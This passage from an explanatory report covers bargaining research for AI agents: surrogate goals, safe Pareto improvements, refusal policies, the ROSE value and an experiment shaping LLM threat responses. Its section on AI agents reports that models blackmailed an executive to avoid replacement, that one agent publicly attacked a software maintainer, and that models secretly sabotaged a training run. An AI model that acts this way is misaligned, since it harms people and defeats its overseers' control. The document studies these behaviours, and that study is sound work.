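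All of this depends on promises the other side can trust. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check afterwards from what happened, such as a promise not to take a certain action. This approach would suit a promise not to run adverts, because Bob could see whether Alice had kept it. It is less suited to a promise not to use a doomsday device, because there may be nobody left to punish a breach.

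### The 2026 experiment

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether a large language model (LLM) can treat a surrogate threat as it treats an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

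The model could only give in or refuse. The researchers asked it about each scenario 20 times to estimate how often it gave in, then compared its response to the surrogate threat with its original response to the ordinary threat. They tried three main methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones. The researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.
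- A three-step method divided the task among separate conversations. In one, the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. In another, it rewrote the surrogate threat as an ordinary one. In the last, it responded to the rewritten threat without having seen the original.

The three-step method includes this separation because a model may refuse more often if it can identify a threat as a surrogate and infer that refusing will hurt nobody.

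The researchers also had to check that the model did not start protecting money from fire for its own sake. They gave it another 1,216 scenarios in which it could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, and measured how much its choices changed.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering at once | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10% |
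| Simple prompt, reasoning before answering | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. If the model finds no surrogate threat, it answers as if it had no surrogate goal. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same.

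The models were old by the time the results appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models they name, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are about as old. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might make fewer such errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would be more or less willing to treat a harmless threat as a serious one.

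A more lasting limitation is that the researchers had to shape the behaviour they were measuring. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A model that treats all threats alike can't show whether a surrogate goal works, so the researchers rewrote the prompts until the models' responses varied more. The experiment therefore shows that developers can make one response match another, but not that the original response is sensible.

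It also tested only the target of the threats. No agent played Alice, so the results don't show whether she would believe in the surrogate goal, switch her threats to it, or make more threats because of it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also point out that the right response will often be less obvious than in their scenarios. For example, if Bob would normally answer hostile adverts with adverts of his own, it isn't clear how he should respond to burnt money.

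### Whether cheaper conflict leads to more of it

The most important objection is that people take more risks when failure would hurt them less. In the earlier example of a lawsuit over 100,000 dollars, where a trial would cost each side 10,000, the two sides settle as long as their estimates of the claimant's chance of winning differ by no more than 20 percentage points. Suppose they agree in advance that, if talks fail, they will use an arbitrator who charges each of them 2,000 and decides as the court would. If they bargain with the arbitrator in mind, they will settle only if the gap between their estimates is at most 4 points.

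If the difference is 30 points, they would have gone to court, and arbitration saves them a combined 16,000 dollars. If it is 10 points, they would have settled without a trial, and now they spend 4,000 dollars on arbitration. Across many lawsuits, the agreement costs the parties more than it saves if it leads to more than four arbitrations that would have been settlements for every trial it replaces.

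The usual reply is that a party should agree to an SPI only if the other side will not bargain harder as a result. DiGiovanni discusses two versions of this condition. Under one, participation independence, a party demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part. In the lawsuit, both sides would make the offers they would have made if the court were their only alternative. They would therefore still settle at a difference of 10 points and use the arbitrator only in disputes that would otherwise have gone to trial.

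The stricter version, foreknowledge independence, also requires that a party's demands not depend on whether it expected its counterpart to take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart would refuse. The agent satisfies participation independence because it makes the same demand in both cases, but it fails the stricter condition because it chose 60% expecting conflict to do little damage. If the counterpart then refuses, the higher demand makes a real fight more likely. DiGiovanni is unsure whether the stricter condition is necessary.

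Vojta Kovařík, a critic of surrogate goals, argues that the usual analysis leaves out decisions the parties make before the threat. For example, travellers might commit to treating toy guns exactly like real ones, hoping that bandits will switch to toys. Once the bandits have switched, the travellers have a reason to commit to resisting, because a toy gun can't hurt them. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns. If each side believes it is moving first, the travellers may commit to resisting while the bandits commit to real guns, and people get shot.

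Oesterheld's answer is to adopt the surrogate goal before deciding on other commitments. An agent that truly hates being shot with a toy gun has no more reason to resist toy guns than real ones. But if its owner fixes the bargaining strategy first and adds the surrogate goal later, the owner, who has nothing to lose from toy guns, has chosen how hard the agent resists. This answer is convincing if the owner hands all later decisions to the agent. It is much weaker if the owner keeps making some of them, as most owners of AI agents now do. Oesterheld acknowledges that it would be a problem if, before adopting surrogate goals, he made many other choices differently because he expected to rely on them later.

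### Whether agents would agree to an SPI

Oesterheld also describes what he calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. The definition of an SPI compares the changed strategies only with the original ones, but a party may have other options. Suppose Bob expects to lose 10 to threats if he does nothing and 6 if he adopts a surrogate goal. The surrogate goal is an improvement, but he has no reason to choose it if moving his business online would reduce his expected loss to 3.

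One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves any strategy. Bob could then choose the strategy he liked best and apply the change to it. Renegotiation comes close, because a party can add it to almost any bargaining plan. But the parties may disagree about what to propose when bargaining fails. One might want to simulate the war, while the other wants to toss a coin because it expects to lose the simulation. This problem, known as the SPI selection problem, could reproduce the dispute that the SPI was supposed to make less harmful.

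*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. It models agents as computer programs that can read one another's code before acting. Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. Under similar conditions, each also prefers to renegotiate to an outcome that gives it at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse.

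Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units and would each lose 40 if they fought. Every efficient outcome hands out all 100 units, so the worst efficient outcome for either agent is getting nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees each agent at least 0 instead of −40. The agents do not need to agree on a fallback in advance, because each can offer a set of acceptable ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) presents this as evidence that sufficiently transparent agents would have their own reasons to avoid catastrophic failures. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation does not guarantee a higher minimum.

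The offer should not reward hard bargaining, so each agent accepts only fallbacks that leave the other no better off than if the other had given in completely. But an agent that gets 0 after refusing is still much better off than one that gets −40, so it may have less reason to compromise. The theorem addresses this with assumptions about the agents' beliefs. If A offers a fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder because of it, A should not expect B to bargain harder, since B would then lose the fallback.

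DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk raises several doubts about these assumptions. An agent may bargain harder against anyone who uses SPIs, without looking closely at how they bargain. One of the paper's algorithms offers an unconditional fallback, which other agents could exploit. The fix seems simple, but nobody has confirmed that it works. The theorem also requires each agent to verify how the other would have acted if it had faced a different program, which is far more than a company can establish today about a rival's AI system. The assumption that both agents commit themselves at the same time may matter less, since unpublished work at CLR suggests that the main argument holds without it.

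DiGiovanni questions whether an agent would choose an SPI when it had the opportunity. He also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without looking for safer alternatives, and to give AI companies low-effort ways to keep SPIs available, so that early systems don't rule them out by accident. He admits that such advice could backfire if it delayed commitments that would have made SPIs easier to adopt. A later guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), describes how to run the tests.

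Progress since April has been modest. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a first round of tests and a benchmark, still in preparation, of how well models understand SPIs. It attributes the slow pace to a shortage of staff, and CLR planned a four-week online course in August to find more researchers. A later post on CLR's research list adds that an agent might also opt out to signal that it is aggressive. CLR has also published plans for 2027 but may still change its priorities after hearing from experts. So few people work on the subject that one more researcher could make a noticeable difference, provided the open problems can be solved.

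### When a surrogate goal pays

How much a surrogate goal is worth depends on whether it leads to more threats. Suppose Bob has an asset worth 50, and his agent gives in to 60% of threats. Without a surrogate goal, the chance that someone threatens him in a given year is 20%. If the agent refuses, the adversary carries out the threat and does harm H. Bob's expected loss is:

0.2 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × H) = 6 + 0.08H

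Now suppose that surrogate goals double the chance of a threat to 40%. An executed threat no longer hurts Bob, but he loses the asset twice as often:

0.4 × 0.6 × 50 = 12

The surrogate goal therefore pays only if 6 + 0.08H is more than 12, which means that H must exceed 75. More generally, if the asset is worth A, the agent gives in with probability c, and threats become m times as frequent, a surrogate goal pays if:

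H > (m − 1) × A × c / (1 − c)

This result depends on how much more common threats become and how readily the agent gives in, not on how common threats were to begin with. The table shows how large H must be when the asset is worth 50.

| Threats become | Agent gives in 30% of the time | Agent gives in 60% of the time | Agent gives in 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more frequent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
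| 1.5 times as frequent | 11 | 37.5 | 225 |
| Twice as frequent | 21 | 75 | 450 |
| Three times as frequent | 43 | 150 | 900 |

An agent that nearly always gives in to threats gains little from a surrogate goal, because threateners rarely carry out their threats against it. Most of its losses are the assets it hands over.

Threats could become more frequent even though Alice's costs and chances of success are supposed to stay the same, because her costs include more than the $100. Spreading false rumours about a restaurant could land her in court, and her conscience might also stop her. Both are less likely if she burns her own money instead. The surrogate threat would have to cost her more cash to make up for this, and Bob would have to guess how much more. No one has measured how often real adversaries would switch to surrogate threats or make new ones.

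### Surrogate goals on the three grounds

On the near-term ground, the test H > 75 applies if the aim is to protect people like Bob. Someone who counted Alice's gains as fully as Bob's losses would treat the transfer of the asset as neutral and count only executed threats as losses. If Alice loses C by carrying out a threat, the expected loss is 0.08 × (H + C) without the surrogate goal and 0.16 × C with it, so the surrogate goal reduces the expected loss whenever H exceeds C. Few people would count an extortioner's gains this way, but the comparison shows that most of the near-term objection to surrogate goals is an objection to extortion.

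The experiment suggests that developers could build such agents for ordinary business use. It is not evidence that businesses now lose much to threats against their AI agents, and a firm that did would have its own incentive to fix the problem. For a surrogate goal to work today, an extortioner would also have to know about it and believe it was real. The near-term case for this research is therefore weak, unless AI agents start threatening one another on a large scale.

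The extinction-focused case depends on what the adversary demands. Suppose someone threatens to release a pathogen that would kill everyone unless an aligned AI system hands over a data centre. If the data centre is worth a thousandth as much as humanity's survival, a surrogate goal helps even if threats become 600 times as frequent. If the adversary instead demands permanent control of the world, giving in is as bad as extinction on the extinction-focused view, so A and H are equal. With the numbers used for Bob, a surrogate goal then raises the chance of a total loss from 20% to 24%, because the system gives in to 60% of twice as many threats. It would help only if threats became less than 1.67 times as frequent.

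Someone focused on preventing extinction should therefore want surrogate goals for systems that might face limited demands backed by catastrophic threats, but should be wary of such goals for any system that could surrender control of humanity's future.

For an upside-focused person, the formula from the previous section gives a loss of s(1 + k) + e without surrogate goals, where s and e are the shares of resources that go to executed threats and to extortioners, and k is the weight of bads. A surrogate goal removes the harm but not the waste, since Alice still burns her money. If threats become m times as frequent and both shares grow in proportion, the loss becomes m(s + e). The table assumes that s is 1% and e is 5%.

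| Weight of bads (k) | Loss without surrogate goals | Loss with them, same number of threats | Loss with them, twice as many threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 12% |
| 9 | 15% | 6% | 12% |
| 99 | 105% | 6% | 12% |

If threats double, surrogate goals are worth adopting only when k is greater than 6. Someone who gives good and bad things equal weight would gain one percentage point at best, and would be worse off if threats rose by more than a sixth. Someone with k = 99 would gain a great deal in either case. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful to people who are already close to a suffering-focused view, or who have another reason to think executed threats would be extremely bad.

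### Renegotiation on the three grounds

Renegotiation has a near-term use, since firms that send AI agents to negotiate will sometimes end up in disputes. But the arbitration clauses already in firms' contracts serve much the same purpose, and they do not require either side to inspect the other's code. Research on renegotiation between programs would be useful mainly where no court or arbitrator can enforce the result, as between hostile states, which would also be the least likely to show each other their systems.

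The case is stronger on the extinction-focused ground. In the doomsday device example, suppose that A would leave people in control of their future and B would not. Suppose also that if they struggle without the device, each has a 40% chance of winning and there is a 20% chance that the struggle destroys humanity. Renegotiation then turns certain loss into a 40% chance of survival. This is worth having unless renegotiation makes such conflicts more than 1.67 times as frequent. If the chance of conflict rises from 10% to 15%, the total risk falls from 10% to 9%, but if it rises to 20%, the total risk rises to 12%. If neither side would leave people in control, renegotiation gains nothing on this ground, however frequent conflicts become.

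A strictly suffering-focused person might not welcome the same agreement. The device would end all suffering on Earth along with everything else, whereas a successful takeover could lead to a vast civilisation with a great deal of suffering. CLR's illustration of renegotiation is therefore easier to defend on extinction-focused grounds than on the suffering-focused grounds that led CLR to study the subject.

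The theorem by DiGiovanni and colleagues, by contrast, is more useful to someone worried about suffering than to someone focused on extinction. It guarantees each party an outcome no worse than giving in completely. If the other side wants total control, giving in completely is already the worst outcome that an extinction-focused person recognises, so the guarantee is empty. For someone worried about suffering, handing everything to an indifferent AI system could be far better than having a threat to create suffering carried out, so the guarantee is very valuable.

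On upside-focused grounds, a simulated conflict has an advantage over a surrogate goal because it prevents the harm and also saves the resources that the parties would have spent on fighting. With s at 1% and k at 1, a simulated conflict is worth up to 2% of the future's value instead of 1%. Neither addresses the 5% that goes to extortioners, because an SPI that works as intended leaves everyone's demands unchanged, including demands that nobody should have been able to make.

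## Bargaining rules that do not reward threats

Safe Pareto improvements leave each side's demands unchanged. Research on threat-resistant bargaining aims to change those demands so that preparing to hurt the other side no longer gives either side an advantage.

### How a threat moves a bargain

The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In the standard theory of bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash founded, the parties choose the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

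(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two parties get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. Suppose Alice's and Bob's firms can earn $100 from a joint project and nothing if they don't agree. The product is largest when each gets $50.

Now suppose Alice can sabotage Bob's business if the talks fail, which would leave him at −60 and her at −10. The product is then largest when Alice gets 75 and Bob gets 25, which leaves each of them 85 better off than if the talks had failed and she had sabotaged him. Without having to carry out the threat, Alice gets 25 more than she would if she couldn't make it.

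If the parties can pay each other freely, Alice's share is 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ is her disagreement payoff and d₂ is Bob's. Any threat that would hurt Bob more than Alice if carried out raises her share by half the difference. She would pay up to 25 to acquire the means of sabotage.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cases where the parties choose their threats. Each party commits to a threat, and they then bargain with the outcome of carrying out both threats as the disagreement point. If Bob can sabotage Alice's firm on the same terms, he will threaten to, and they will again split the money equally. But a breakdown would now leave each of them at −70, costing them 240 in total instead of 100. Neither would benefit from giving up the threat alone, because that party's share would fall from 50 to 25.

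### Refusing every threat

Bob could refuse ever to give in. If Alice knows this, she gains nothing by threatening him, and if she carries out the threat, she loses the deal and the resources she spends on the sabotage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many people feel strongly that one should not give in because a target that does so encourages others to extort it too.

Bob would have to know what counts as a threat. A bank that will repossess his house if he stops paying the mortgage is not threatening him, because it would do so for its own benefit whether or not the warning changed his behaviour. If he ignores the bank's warning, he loses the house. Readers of Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) proposed that a warning is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the person who made it worse off than if they had never made it.

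Threateners have a reason to hide that they are trying to influence their target. Alice could send an employee who has no authority to negotiate, so that arguing with him is as useless as arguing with a boulder rolling down a hill. Samin answers that Bob should dodge natural boulders but not those that somebody set rolling to make him move, which is good advice as long as he can tell them apart.

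A deeper difficulty is that a threatener can be as stubborn as its target. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If each regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat and refuses to give in to it, they crash. In reply to Samin, a commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out that a target wants to make threats pointless by always refusing, while a threatener wants to make refusal pointless by threatening regardless. Targets might have an advantage because they can cooperate with one another, but the commenter thought that other factors could favour the threateners.

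### Refusing some of the time

A target can make bad offers unprofitable while still accepting some of them. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two programs play a game in which each gets 12 points if they cooperate throughout and 8 if they never do. One of them will accept only a deal that gives it 14 and the other 9. The other would gain a point by accepting, but a program that accepts such offers will receive no other kind.

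Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. The program could accept 10 points if the other got 11. It should not accept 11 if the other got 13, even though refusing would mean giving up a point. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the idea by giving each player its own "fair set" of outcomes, which it does not count as exploitation.

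Samin explains a later version, from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, in which the target randomizes its answer. Suppose Alice proposes how to divide a pie of 10, and both get nothing if Bob refuses. Bob thinks 5 each is fair, but Alice offers him 4 and keeps 6. If he accepts with probability p, she expects 6p, which is less than the 5 she would get from a fair split if p is below 5/6. So he should accept with a probability just under 5/6, or about 83%. More generally, if she offers him x, where x is less than 5, he should accept with a probability just under 5/(10 − x).

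| Alice's offer to Bob | Bob accepts just under | Alice expects just under | Bob expects just under | Average amount lost to failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accepts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 63% | 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Alice does best by offering 5. If she offers less, through stubbornness or an honest mistake, Bob still gets something on average, whereas he would get nothing if he refused every unfair offer.

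The same method works for threats. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash costs each of them 100. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each expects 2. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve with probability p of about 97%, so that the committed driver expects 5p − 100(1 − p), slightly less than 2. A driver who never gave in would crash every time against this opponent, instead of 3% of the time.

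In the joint project, Alice would get 50 from a fair deal, 75 if Bob gave in to her threat, and −10 if he refused and she sabotaged him. Bob can therefore give in up to 71% of the time without making the threat worthwhile. If there were no project and Alice simply demanded 25 from him, she would risk only the 10 she loses by sabotaging him, so he could give in at most 29% of the time. If she lost nothing by sabotaging him, he could never give in without making the threat worthwhile. The rule is therefore most useful between parties who have good reasons to deal with each other anyway, and least useful against pure extortion.

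### A fair share that threats cannot move

Samin's rule doesn't determine what is fair, so Bob needs a separate standard of fairness that doesn't change when Alice gains the ability to sabotage him. If he used Nash's formula, he would conclude that 25 was his fair share once she had that ability, and he would accept it every time.

The ROSE value, which dates from 2022, is an attempt at a bargaining rule that does not reward threats. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". Its inventor wanted to replace the CoCo value, a solution for games in which players can pay each other. The problem with the CoCo value, according to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, is that it depends on an imagined contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, so hurting an opponent is as useful as helping oneself.

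Suppose Alice has a workshop next to Bob's office, and Bob can do nothing except pay her. She has three options:

| Alice's action | Alice gets | Bob gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a noisy machine | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Use a quiet machine | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Sound a siren all day | 35 | −60 | −25 |

Alice and Bob should agree on the quiet machine, since it has the highest total payoff, and then need only settle how much Bob should pay Alice. Under the CoCo value, he must pay her 57.5 because she could sound the siren, and he ends up with −7.5. If she had no siren, he would pay 30. Under the ROSE value, he pays 10 whether or not she has the siren, and each of them ends up with 40. Alice would also get 40 from the noisy machine, her best choice if she ignored Bob.

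In games like this, where only one player can act and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms:

- Each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing.
- The players never settle for an outcome if another would be better for both.
- The player who acts never does worse because it has more actions to choose from.
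- Giving a player a free button that destroys the other's payoff changes nothing.

The proof starts with a simpler game in which Alice can choose either an outcome that gives each player 40 or the quiet machine, which is even better for Bob. By the first axiom, each must get at least 40. The total is at most 80, so each gets exactly 40. Adding buttons that let Alice destroy payoffs does not change this solution. Adding the noisy machine and the siren does not change it either, because she could already produce the same payoffs by choosing 40 each and pressing the buttons.

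Finally, suppose we remove the buttons and the option of 40 each, leaving only her three real actions. She still gets 40, because losing actions can't help her and the noisy machine guarantees her that much. Bob gets the other 40, since they won't waste any of the total.

If both players can act, the ROSE value is the average of two imagined games, one in which Alice moves first and one in which Bob does. The first mover chooses a strategy and pays the other just enough to cooperate with it. The second mover then offers to switch to the plan with the highest total, pays the first mover what it would have got, and keeps the rest. With M as the highest possible total, Alice's value is:

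M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2

S₁ is the most Alice can extract by moving first. For each of her strategies, we subtract the most Bob could get for himself from the highest combined payoff his response could produce. S₁ is the largest of these differences, and S₂ is the same quantity with the roles reversed. If Alice destroys 60 of Bob's payoff whatever he does, both numbers fall by 60, so she gains nothing.

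With three or more players, the value is an average over every order in which they could move. An earlier version, which treated the players as two opposing teams, sometimes gave a player less than it could secure alone. In the inventor's example, the players are a bomb and the members of a household, and the bomb will explode unless someone pays it a dollar. The earlier version gives the bomb a negative amount, so nobody pays it the dollar and it explodes.

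The ROSE value has a large gap, which its inventor acknowledges. The button in the last axiom destroys Bob's payoff whatever he does, but most threats are conditional on his refusal. In the joint project, suppose Bob could also pay Alice from his own money. If she moves first, she can demand 160, because that leaves him at −60, no worse off than if she sabotaged him. If he moves first, he can hold her to −10. Her average is 75, the same as she gets under Nash's theory.

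If Bob has nothing to give beyond his share of the 100, the ROSE value gives Alice 50 however terrible her threat is, whereas Nash's formula would give her everything if the threat were bad enough. Here the disagreement point only limits how much each side can ask for. Ray and Vohra (2024) make a similar change in a theory of bargaining among groups, treating what a coalition could threaten as a constraint on the deal rather than subtracting it from payoffs, as Nash does with disagreement points.

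A bargaining rule that protects against threats can also produce results that look unfair. A reader raised the case of a baker who has already baked a loaf and must either sell it to one customer or throw it away. The ROSE price is one cent, because the baker has no better use for the bread. He could avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes, but then he has to know what the customer will want.

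Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so the parties could still fight over which to use. The inventor of ROSE suggests another round of bargaining to choose one, but is unsure how it would work. The inventor has found a candidate successor that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but much of it still needs checking.

### Disagreement about fairness and policies nobody can see

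Suppose Alice and Bob both use the probabilistic rule, and each believes they deserve 6 out of 10. Alice offers Bob 4 and keeps 6. Bob thinks she deserves only 4, so he accepts with a probability just under 4/6. A third of their deals fail, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. If each believed they deserved 8, three-quarters of the deals would fail.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. With claims of 6 each, both would get 4. Bob would do better than under Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule, which gives him an expected 2.7. But neither side would lose anything by claiming more, and even a slightly spiteful agent might do so to hurt the other. Another reader defended Yudkowsky's rule because agents who claim too much under it get less themselves.

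A bargainer can exploit this rule by making repeated offers. Suppose Alice first offers Bob 1 out of 10, and offers 5 if he refuses. If Bob treats each offer separately, he accepts the first with a probability just under 5/9, and Alice expects about 7.2. Samin suggests that Bob should refuse until Alice won't improve her offer, and only then apply the rule. But Alice may have an honest reason to improve her offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth. If Bob can't tell an honest reason from a trick, he will have to turn down some good deals or let himself be exploited.

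A policy can deter only those who know about it. If Alice expects Bob to accept any offer, she will offer him 4 and he will refuse one time in six, which costs them both money without deterring her low offer. Samin expects advanced agents to understand one another's policies and therefore to make few threats.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) disputes this. Bob doesn't adjust his policy to Alice's because she could then exploit him, so he can't be confident that she will adjust hers to his. She may reason that many targets give in to someone who won't back down. The rule would solve the whole problem if almost all capable agents adopted it, but agents that learned to bargain against different opponents may have learned different lessons. They may also face high-stakes disputes before they can reason well about them.

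Bob also has to know how much Alice would lose by carrying out her threat. Suppose she demands 25 from him with no project at stake, and he gives in 28% of the time because he thinks she would lose 10 by carrying out the sabotage. If she would lose only 2, she expects to gain about 5.6 from each threat. Alice therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much she would lose. Samin advises refusing altogether if the other side's payoffs are unknown, which prevents exploitation but leads to more threats being carried out.

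*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a related problem, in which one party claims resources and the other sees the claim only imperfectly. Conflict then sometimes occurs even if both parties know each other's preferences exactly, and the risk grows as the responder's view of the claim gets less clear. If the parties meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims as long as the claimant knows what the responder saw. If only the responder knows this, deterrence may be impossible. A developer that wants its agents to deter threats would therefore need to publish a policy of refusal and also let other agents check how its agents interpret an offer.

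### AI agents that threaten and AI agents that yield

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reports tests of 16 leading models in a fictional company. Each model managed the company's email, from which it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In the main version, the model also had instructions to pursue a goal that the company was abandoning. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o did so in only 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick did so only after a small change to the prompt.

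Anthropic designed the situation to leave the models no other way to protect their goals. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. Models that faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals did not misbehave. At the time, the company knew of no such behaviour in real use. The results therefore show that models could think of and carry out blackmail without anyone telling them to, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

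The scenario is also a hard case for the rules above. A model that expects to be shut down within hours has little to lose by carrying out its threat, so the probabilistic rule requires the executive to refuse almost every time. Even if the executive were certain to refuse, the model would have little reason not to try.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also mention a real incident in which a maintainer of an open-source software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The attack harmed him before he could refuse a demand, so a policy of refusing such demands could have protected him only by deterring the agent.

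Better bargaining rules would not stop an agent that can get what it wants by sabotage, because it has no need to bargain or make threats. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, models working on a research project at an AI company had objected to a planned training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the run in 11 of 20 trials. Among the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything similar, and only once. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these rates are not estimates of what happens in practice.

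There is less evidence on how AI agents respond to threats. In early trials of the surrogate-goal experiment, some models refused every threat and others gave in even to pointless ones. Neither response would discourage threats without causing needless conflict. The experiment had no live threatener, and the executive in Anthropic's tests was fictional, so neither measured whether agents make fewer threats against a target known to refuse them.

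### Who gains when targets refuse

Refusal reduces the number of threats and the amount that extortioners gain, but it makes each remaining threat more likely to end in harm. In the earlier example with the asset, Bob gives in to 60% of threats. If he always refuses, he never loses the asset, but he suffers harm whenever someone carries out a threat. If extortioners always follow through, his refusal reduces the number of threats carried out only if it deters more than 60% of threats.

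Threateners may not always follow through. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible and can make others fear the threatener. Its author expects the overall effect on the threatener's reputation to be bad in most cases, but considers this far from clear.

Whether refusal is worth it also depends on how much bad things weigh against good ones. In the earlier formula for the loss from threats, s(1 + k) + e, suppose refusal reduces the extortioners' share e to zero but multiplies the share s that goes to executed threats by t. It is then an improvement if:

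t < 1 + e / (s(1 + k))

The table again uses assumed values of 1% for s and 5% for e. As in Bob's case, targets used to give in 60% of the time, and threateners always carry out their threats when refused.

| Weight of bads (k) | Refusal is worthwhile if executed threats grow by a factor of less than | Share of threats it must deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | None |
| 9 | 1.5 | More than 40% |
| 99 | 1.05 | More than 58% |
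| No finite k is large enough | 1 | More than 60% |

Upside-focused and suffering-focused people should therefore weigh refusal differently. Someone with k = 1 should favour it even if it deters nobody, because it keeps resources away from extortioners, whereas someone who cares only about preventing suffering should favour it only if it deters more than half of threats. The gap is smaller if the extorted resources would otherwise have gone towards preventing suffering, since the suffering-focused person then also has a reason to protect them.

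Suffering-focused and upside-focused people should also differ on how often to refuse. Against pure extortion, Bob could give in just under 29% of the time without making threats profitable. If the aim is only to reduce executed threats, giving in that often lowers the share of threats the policy must deter to 44%, from 60% under total refusal. A suffering-focused person has a strong reason to give in as often as is safe. An upside-focused person with a low k can leave a larger safety margin by refusing more often, which also protects Bob if he has overestimated how much Alice would lose from the threat.

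For someone focused on extinction, the value of refusing depends on what the threatener wants. If someone backs a demand for a data centre with a deadly pathogen, as in the earlier example, refusal is better with Bob's figures only if it deters more than 60% of such threats. If the demand is for permanent control of the world, refusal helps if it deters any threats at all. Surrogate goals, by contrast, work best against limited demands, so an extinction-focused person has reason to support both kinds of research.

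The near-term case for these rules is stronger than the one for surrogate goals, because an AI agent has already tried to coerce someone outside a laboratory. But much of the remedy is ordinary safety training that stops agents from making threats. Bargaining research can add a sound policy for agents that receive threats. Firms have a commercial reason to want agents that don't give in too easily, although each would prefer that others take the losses involved in showing that threats don't work. A developer whose model negotiates for thousands of firms is better placed to take those losses, because it can adopt one policy for all of them and benefit from the deterrence.

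The research could achieve more in the longer run if DiGiovanni is right about advanced agents than if Samin is, because on Samin's view there is little left for researchers to prevent.

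## Preventing commitment races

A policy of refusing threats works best if the other side learns of it before making any. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit to a policy early. If both rush, they may commit to incompatible demands. Research on commitment races looks for ways to remove the incentive to rush or make rushing harmless.

### Why it pays to bind oneself first

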